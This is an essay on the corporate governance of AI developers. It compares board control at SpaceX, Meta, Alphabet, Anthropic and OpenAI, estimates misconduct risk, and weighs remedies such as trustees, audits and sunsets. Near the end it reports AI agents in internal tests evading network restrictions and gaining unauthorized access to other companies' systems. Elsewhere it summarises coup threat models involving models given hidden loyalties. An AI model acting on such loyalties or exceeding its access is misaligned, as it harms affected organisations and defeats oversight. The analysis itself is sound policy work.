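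No court or shareholder vote overturned Altman's dismissal from OpenAI. The directors had the legal power to remove him, but without employees the company would have been worth little to the nonprofit's mission or to anyone else. Altman had no votes, and his return depended on employees and investors who could withhold labor or money. The same kind of pressure helped to force out Uber's founder, even though he had most of the votes.

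The episode leaves open whether a board can remove the leader of an AI developer. OpenAI's directors did not prepare their largest investor for the decision, settle on a lasting successor or explain their reasons. A board that had published findings of serious misconduct might have kept the support of enough employees. But those employees' shares could still have lost much of their value, and a rival employer would still have been ready to hire them.

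The OpenAI Foundation has a similar power today and is similarly vulnerable to pressure from the staff. Anthropic's rules give employees a formal role in disputes over the designated director, which could keep such a dispute from leading to a mass resignation. But if employees side with a popular chief executive, as OpenAI's did, their vote could deprive the trust of the seat it needs for a majority.

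| Company and kind of control | Who elects the board | Who can dismiss the chief executive | Leaders' votes and equity | What would end the arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX: one person | Class B holders elect most directors; all shareholders elect the rest | Only Class B holders, among whom Musk has the majority | Musk: about 82.4% of votes, 42% of equity | Musk losing his majority of the Class B votes |
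| Meta: one person | All shareholders; Zuckerberg's votes decide | The board, which Zuckerberg can replace | Zuckerberg: about 61% and 13–14% (2025) | Zuckerberg selling or giving away enough ten-vote shares |
| Alphabet: two founders | All shareholders; Page and Brin decide if they agree | The board, which the two can replace together | Page and Brin: about 52% and 6% together (2025) | A disagreement, or a fairly small sale by either |
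| Anthropic: seven founders and a trust | The trust elects four directors; the general vote elects three | The board; the trust's four directors are enough if they agree | Founders: 50.1% of general votes through Class F, about 10% of equity | Class F: fewer than three founders in the LLC for 90 days. Class T: no expiry date |
| OpenAI: a foundation | The foundation | The company's board, which the foundation can replace | Altman: no controlling votes, no equity from the 2025 restructuring | A change to the foundation's rights and the agreement with the attorneys general |

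## What the corporate evidence implies for AI developers

Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg can keep their jobs as long as they hold enough votes, while directors have at least the formal power to dismiss Sam Altman or Dario Amodei. Research on ordinary companies is of little use for judging some of the fears about this difference, because most of it concerns money and most of the insiders studied had larger stakes or weaker control than the leaders of AI developers.

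### Harms that the studies leave out

Researchers have compared companies' share prices, pay, acquisitions, chief executives' departures, accounts and SEC investigations, but the gravest warnings about AI developers concern harm to people who own no shares. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could use AI to take over a state, describes three dangers. A leader could replace soldiers, officials or staff with AI systems that obey only the leader. The head of an AI company could give its systems a hidden loyalty, which they would pass on to the systems they help to build. A few people could also keep the most capable models for themselves and use them for hacking, weapons design or political strategy.

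*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) adds that AI companies already use new systems internally, sometimes long before release, and may eventually keep their best ones in-house permanently. A small group could then have abilities that nobody outside the company knew about.

Both arguments depend on what advanced AI would make possible, so they would hold even if no dual-class founder had ever committed misconduct, and a study of executive pay cannot confirm them.

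| Possible abuse at an AI developer | Closest corporate evidence | How well it transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Taking money from the company | Studies of pay and insider deals; Hollinger and Adelphia | Fairly well |
| Spending on projects that suit the leader | Studies of acquisitions and capital spending | Partly, because AI projects are harder to value |
| Falsifying the accounts | Studies of accruals and restatements | Fairly well, but they don't show that dual-class companies are worse |
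| Misleading the public about a model's safety | The FTC's privacy case against Facebook | Weakly, because it is one case about a different product |
| Using AI to seize political power | None | Not at all |

A leader who cheats shareholders might also be more willing to deceive the public, but none of the corporate studies tests this. Cheating shareholders and deceiving the public do not always go together. Meta, for example, stayed very profitable through its privacy scandal.

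### Owners unlike those in the samples

Masulis and colleagues provide the best evidence that a wide gap between votes and equity raises agency costs. They measured the gap as a ratio, and some AI leaders' ratios are far outside the range that their data covered well.

| Insiders | Votes | Equity | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average in Masulis and colleagues' sample | 66.8% | 39.4% | 2.2 (average of the companies' ratios) |
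| Musk at SpaceX | 82.4% | 42% | 2.0 |
| Zuckerberg at Meta | 61% | 13–14% | about 4.5 |
| Seven founders of Anthropic | 50.1% | about 10% | about 5 |
| Page and Brin at Alphabet | 52% | 6% | about 9 |
| Anthropic's founders after their planned gifts | 50.1% | about 2% | about 25 |

Musk looks like a typical insider by this measure. The old results give absurd answers when applied to Anthropic's founders after their gifts. In Masulis and colleagues' regression, an extra dollar of capital spending added 77 cents to shareholders' wealth at a ratio of 1, and each further point of the ratio lowered that figure by 19 cents. At a ratio of 25, the extra dollar would reduce shareholders' wealth by $3.79, more than if the company had wasted the whole dollar. The ratio also overstates the founders' power, because the general vote elects only three of Anthropic's seven directors.

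Secure control is also rare in the research on turnover, since few of the dual-class chief executives Aran and colleagues followed held a majority of the votes.

The trust at Anthropic and the foundation at OpenAI have even fewer precedents. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, found only one earlier company, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, in which people with a social mission who answered to nobody could override profit-seeking investors. Foundations or trusts also control Novo Nordisk and Hershey, but Fried and Reiter left these out because the missions of those foundations and trusts closely fit investors' interests.

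### How far a modest association moves an estimate

Suppose someone puts the chance that the leader of an AI developer will commit serious misconduct at 10%, and then learns that the leader is a founder. The largest relevant number in the research on law enforcement is Bai and colleagues' finding that founder-led companies faced 18% more SEC investigations. If founder leadership raised the risk of misconduct by the same proportion, the new estimate would be

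10% × 1.18 = 11.8%

This is only an illustration, because the 18% refers to investigations, not guilt, and most of the founders had no extra votes. If half of the extra investigations reflected extra wrongdoing and the other half reflected suspicion of famous people, the estimate would be 10.9%.

The starting figure affects the result much more than the corporate evidence does. Someone who starts at 5% moves to 5.9%, and someone who starts at 20% moves to 23.6%. They still disagree by a factor of four, and the corporate evidence does little to show which of them is right.

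The chance that a leader attempts abuse is only one part of the danger. A fuller estimate multiplies three quantities:

expected harm = A × S × H

where A is the chance that the leader attempts serious abuse, S is the chance that nobody stops it in time, and H is the harm it does if nobody stops it. Leone and Liu's study of false accounts gives a rough idea of how S might differ, since 51% of hired chief executives and 71% of founders kept their jobs. The last row of the table assumes a controller whom nobody can stop.

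| Leader | A | S | A × S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired chief executive | 10% | 51% | 5.1% |
| Founder | 11.8% | 71% | 8.4% |
| Founder whom nobody can stop | 11.8% | 100% | 11.8% |

The founder's figure is 64% higher than the hired executive's, and most of the increase comes from S. The inputs are crude because dismissal is a poor measure of whether a leader was stopped. A board that dismisses someone after a restatement has acted too late to prevent the false accounts, and courts or regulators can stop a leader who keeps the job. A and S are also connected, because a leader who expects to get away with misconduct has more reason to attempt it.

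AI could raise S beyond anything in the corporate record. Travis Kalanick and Adam Neumann had the votes to stay at Uber and WeWork, but they still depended on employees, investors and banks. Forethought points out that even dictators rely on people who can refuse to cooperate, and argues that AI workers could end this dependence. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement noting that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. If AI could do their work, employees would have less power to force a leader out, or to bring one back as OpenAI's staff did with Altman.

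No corporate study measures H. The Rigas family's fraud bankrupted Adelphia, a cable company. Forethought considers a larger harm, in which leaders could use millions of AI systems to stay in power indefinitely, though it notes that this would require AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025. Harm on that scale can justify strong precautions even if A is low, but it is not evidence that A is high.

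### When the private benefit is influence or a mission

The limit from the incentive inequality, (1 − α)/α for a controller with a fraction α of the equity, differs widely among the leaders of AI developers:

| Leader | Equity | Largest loss accepted per dollar of private benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Musk | 42% | $1.38 |
| Zuckerberg | about 13.5% | $6.41 |
| Each Anthropic founder | about 1.4% | $70 |
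| Each Anthropic founder after the gifts | about 0.28% | $356 |

Altman received no equity in OpenAI's restructuring, so the formula sets no limit on the loss he would accept. But the formula assumes that the leader can't be removed, and OpenAI's board can dismiss him.

The last row treats money promised to charity as worthless to the founder, which is probably wrong. If a founder values each dollar that goes to charity at w dollars of personal wealth, the effective stake is 0.28% + (w × 1.12%). The stake is 1.4% for a founder who values both equally and 0.84% for one who values the charity's money half as much.

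A small percentage stake can also be worth a fortune. Each Anthropic founder's 240 million shares were worth about $19.9 billion at the IPO price. A founder would lose only $14 million if the company wasted $1 billion, but nearly $20 billion if it collapsed. Sonnenfeld and Tian (2026), in *SpaceX’s supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*, argue on similar grounds that controllers stay committed as their percentage falls, because most of their wealth and reputation still depend on the company. This argument addresses fears of reckless bets better than fears of small-scale self-dealing. It does not apply to a founder who has already given away most of their shares.

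A bigger problem is that ΔB, the extra private benefit, need not be money. Adams and Ferreira quote Musk explaining that he wanted more control of Tesla because he was not comfortable "building a robot army here and then being ousted" on the advice of firms that guide shareholders' votes. A person might value control over such technology more than any sum of money. A large equity stake would then do little to restrain them, so Musk's 42% of SpaceX is less reassuring than it looks in the table.

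The private benefit could also be safety. Suppose that delaying a model would cost a company $10 billion. A founder with 1.4% of the equity would bear $140 million of this, compared with $4.2 billion for one with 42%. If both care equally about avoiding an accident, the founder with the smaller stake will delay more readily. A delay for safety enters the inequality in the same way as a vanity project, because both give the founder a benefit that other shareholders don't share. A small stake therefore frees leaders to follow their own aims, whether or not those aims are good for the public.

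### Insulation and Anthropic's training delay

The best argument for protecting AI leaders from shareholders is that safety can cost money. A leader who fears dismissal after a bad quarter may release a model too early or cut spending on security. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission.

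Amodei's essay appeared on November 30, 2026, ten days after Anthropic's IPO closed. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage announcing the delay. Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model (the first stage, in which the model learns from very large amounts of data) by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended, and the security of its weights, the files that contain the trained model. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks a very substantial delay because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

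The delay looks much smaller when measured by its effect on dangerous capabilities. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled this effect in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. The model's median estimate is that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by two to three days, or 5% to 7% of six weeks. Research continued during the delay, so Anthropic could keep improving its methods. The group thinks the model's estimate is slightly too low.

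Amodei also promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on more capable AI. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to this wait throughout a period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the full automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the promise far too weak and compares it to slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 85 while driving near a precipice in thick fog.

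These estimates measure time gained before dangerous capabilities arrive. Anthropic's stated reasons were better security and alignment, which could be worth more than three days if the work succeeds. Security matters, for example, because a thief who steals a model's weights can use the model without the developer's safeguards.

Anthropic's six-week delay fits the argument for insulation but is weak evidence for it. Shareholders do not vote on training schedules at any large company, and Anthropic's might have accepted a delay that made a costly theft less likely. Nobody has shown that a similar company with ordinary shares would have refused to wait.

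The same people could also have chosen not to delay. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had interpreted Anthropic's IPO filing to mean that the company would not slow down alone, apart from admitting outside evaluators, and that it expected to lose to its rivals unless it used AI to improve its own AI. Anthropic's leaders then delayed anyway, and nothing in the share structure stops them from changing course again.

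Voting control protects a founder from shareholders but not from competitors. A founder with 82% of the votes still loses customers and staff if a rival releases a better model. The employees' statement describes intense pressure on each company not to slow down alone, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warned that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom. Fried and Reiter doubt that mission-minded overseers at one or two companies would do society much good, since other companies would take the profitable opportunities those companies gave up.

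Insulation can also speed up AI development. Sonnenfeld and Tian's main example of its benefits is Alphabet, whose founders ignored analysts' calls to cut spending on AI, including DeepMind, and on the self-driving car company Waymo. Sonnenfeld and Tian credit the founders' votes with Alphabet's strong position in AI today. That outcome was good for shareholders, but it helped create the race that Amodei now wants to slow.

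### Leaders who abandon safety

A cautious founder may become less cautious or choose a reckless successor. A founder with enough votes to refuse investors' demands for speed could also refuse directors' demands for care.

Giving power back to ordinary shareholders would help only where safety and profit coincide. Suppose releasing a model early earns the company $5 billion and carries a 1% chance of doing $2 trillion of damage to other people. The expected damage is $20 billion. If the company is worth $300 billion and would go bankrupt after such a disaster, its shareholders expect to lose only $3 billion, so the release makes them $2 billion richer on average. A shareholder with money only in the AI company would therefore want a leader who released the model. Investors who own shares in many companies would have some reason for caution, because they would suffer from the wider damage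 too.

Independent trustees could refuse such a release, since they don't share in the profit. Critics usually worry that the company's need for investors' money and its employees' share ownership will lead trustees to do too little. Fried and Reiter argue that trustees may also do too much, and harm both investors and the trustees' own cause.

Their main case is Ben & Jerry's. Unilever, a consumer goods company, bought the ice cream maker in 2000 and agreed to let independent directors, who choose their own successors, override it to protect the brand's social mission. In July 2021 the directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Several US states sold their Unilever securities, and Unilever and the directors fought in court. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, against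 the directors' wishes.

Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in OpenAI's attempt to dismiss Altman, after which leading safety researchers eventually left the company. In Gioino (2026), *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, Fried adds that some of those researchers, including Ilya Sutskever, left to start their own companies without overseers of this kind.

Two cases are too few to show how often trustees fail, and nobody knows whether OpenAI would be safer today if its directors had done nothing. Both groups of directors lost because someone else had more practical power. This suggests that trustees need a way to make their decisions last, which is a different lesson from the one Fried and Reiter draw. Fried and Reiter do not claim to know whether overseers whom investors cannot remove are bad for society.

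Fried told Gioino that he expects Anthropic's trustees to back off when investors strongly object, because a large enough majority of investors can end the trust's power. Fried and Reiter accept that this also makes the trustees more likely to give way when safety is expensive.

### Remedies and the gaps they fill

Each common proposal deals with a different obstacle to stopping a leader:

| Remedy | Gap it fills | Main gap it leaves |
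|---|---|---|
| Time-based sunset | Shareholders can never outvote the controller | Harm that is profitable, or that happens before the date |
| Removal for cause | A controller who has broken the law refuses to leave | Lawful recklessness and misconduct that nobody has proved |
| Independent trustees | Shareholders would profit from the harm | Trustees may lack information or the support of staff |
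| Outside audits | Insiders have hidden or missed a problem | Auditors may have no power to act on what they find |
| Whistleblower protection | Only insiders know about the misconduct | AI systems may do the work with no human witnesses |

A sunset clause may take effect too late for AI. A seven-year limit would have ended Musk's extra votes at SpaceX in June 2033. *AI Behind Closed Doors* cites estimates from company leaders and independent experts that AI could match general human abilities by 2030. The case for a limit of about seven years also rests on data about company value, which do not indicate when a leader becomes dangerous to the public.

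Removal for cause works faster if someone other than the controller makes the decision. At SpaceX, Musk's own votes settle whether he stays. A charter could instead suspend a controller's extra votes when a court or regulator finds serious misconduct. Beneish and colleagues found that boards dismissed chief executives over false accounts more often where the SEC had acted, which suggests that official action matters. But a formal finding can take years, and neither remedy would apply to a founder who takes a huge but lawful risk with a new model.

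Trustees and directors can object to lawful risks only if they know about them. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes how hard it can be to learn of risks even without deceit. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal tests got around network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, another AI company. Engineers noticed some unauthorized traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. Anthropic then checked about 141,000 records of its tests and eventually found four cases in which its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems.

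Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have roughly the same access as employees. Amodei wants the law to require them at all frontier companies, and Lifland supports this. Rosenbacke and colleagues object that outside evaluators can observe and warn but cannot stop anything. They want a supervisor with the authority to halt a system, granted first by contract and later by law. As a start, they ask companies to publish who can stop a system, how long they have had that power, and whether anyone has used or tested it. A company could do this alone without slowing down or revealing what its models can do.

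Protecting whistleblowers makes audits more useful, because employees can tell auditors where to look. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that companies record any objection before a decision, and that only the supervisor learns who made it. They compare this to the cord that lets any worker stop a Toyota production line without punishment. Such protection becomes less useful as AI takes over the work. For example, if a chief executive has AI systems insert a hidden loyalty into the next model, there may be no employee to report it.

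Forethought therefore recommends training AI systems to refuse such requests, inspecting models and their training data for secret loyalties, and designing security that holds even against senior executives. It also wants several independent groups to have access to the most capable models, so that no small group has a monopoly on them.

A powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards, as Forethought concedes, but not government oversight or limits that the technology itself enforces. The distinction matters most at SpaceX and Meta, where Musk and Zuckerberg have the votes to defeat any shareholder proposal for a sunset or a board of trustees. If they opposed such limits, only a law, a regulator or an important customer could make them accept them. Amodei proposes that the government be able to block both the release of a model and its training or use inside the company. Unlike a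 change to one company's charter, such a law would also bind its US competitors, so being careful would put the company at less of a disadvantage.
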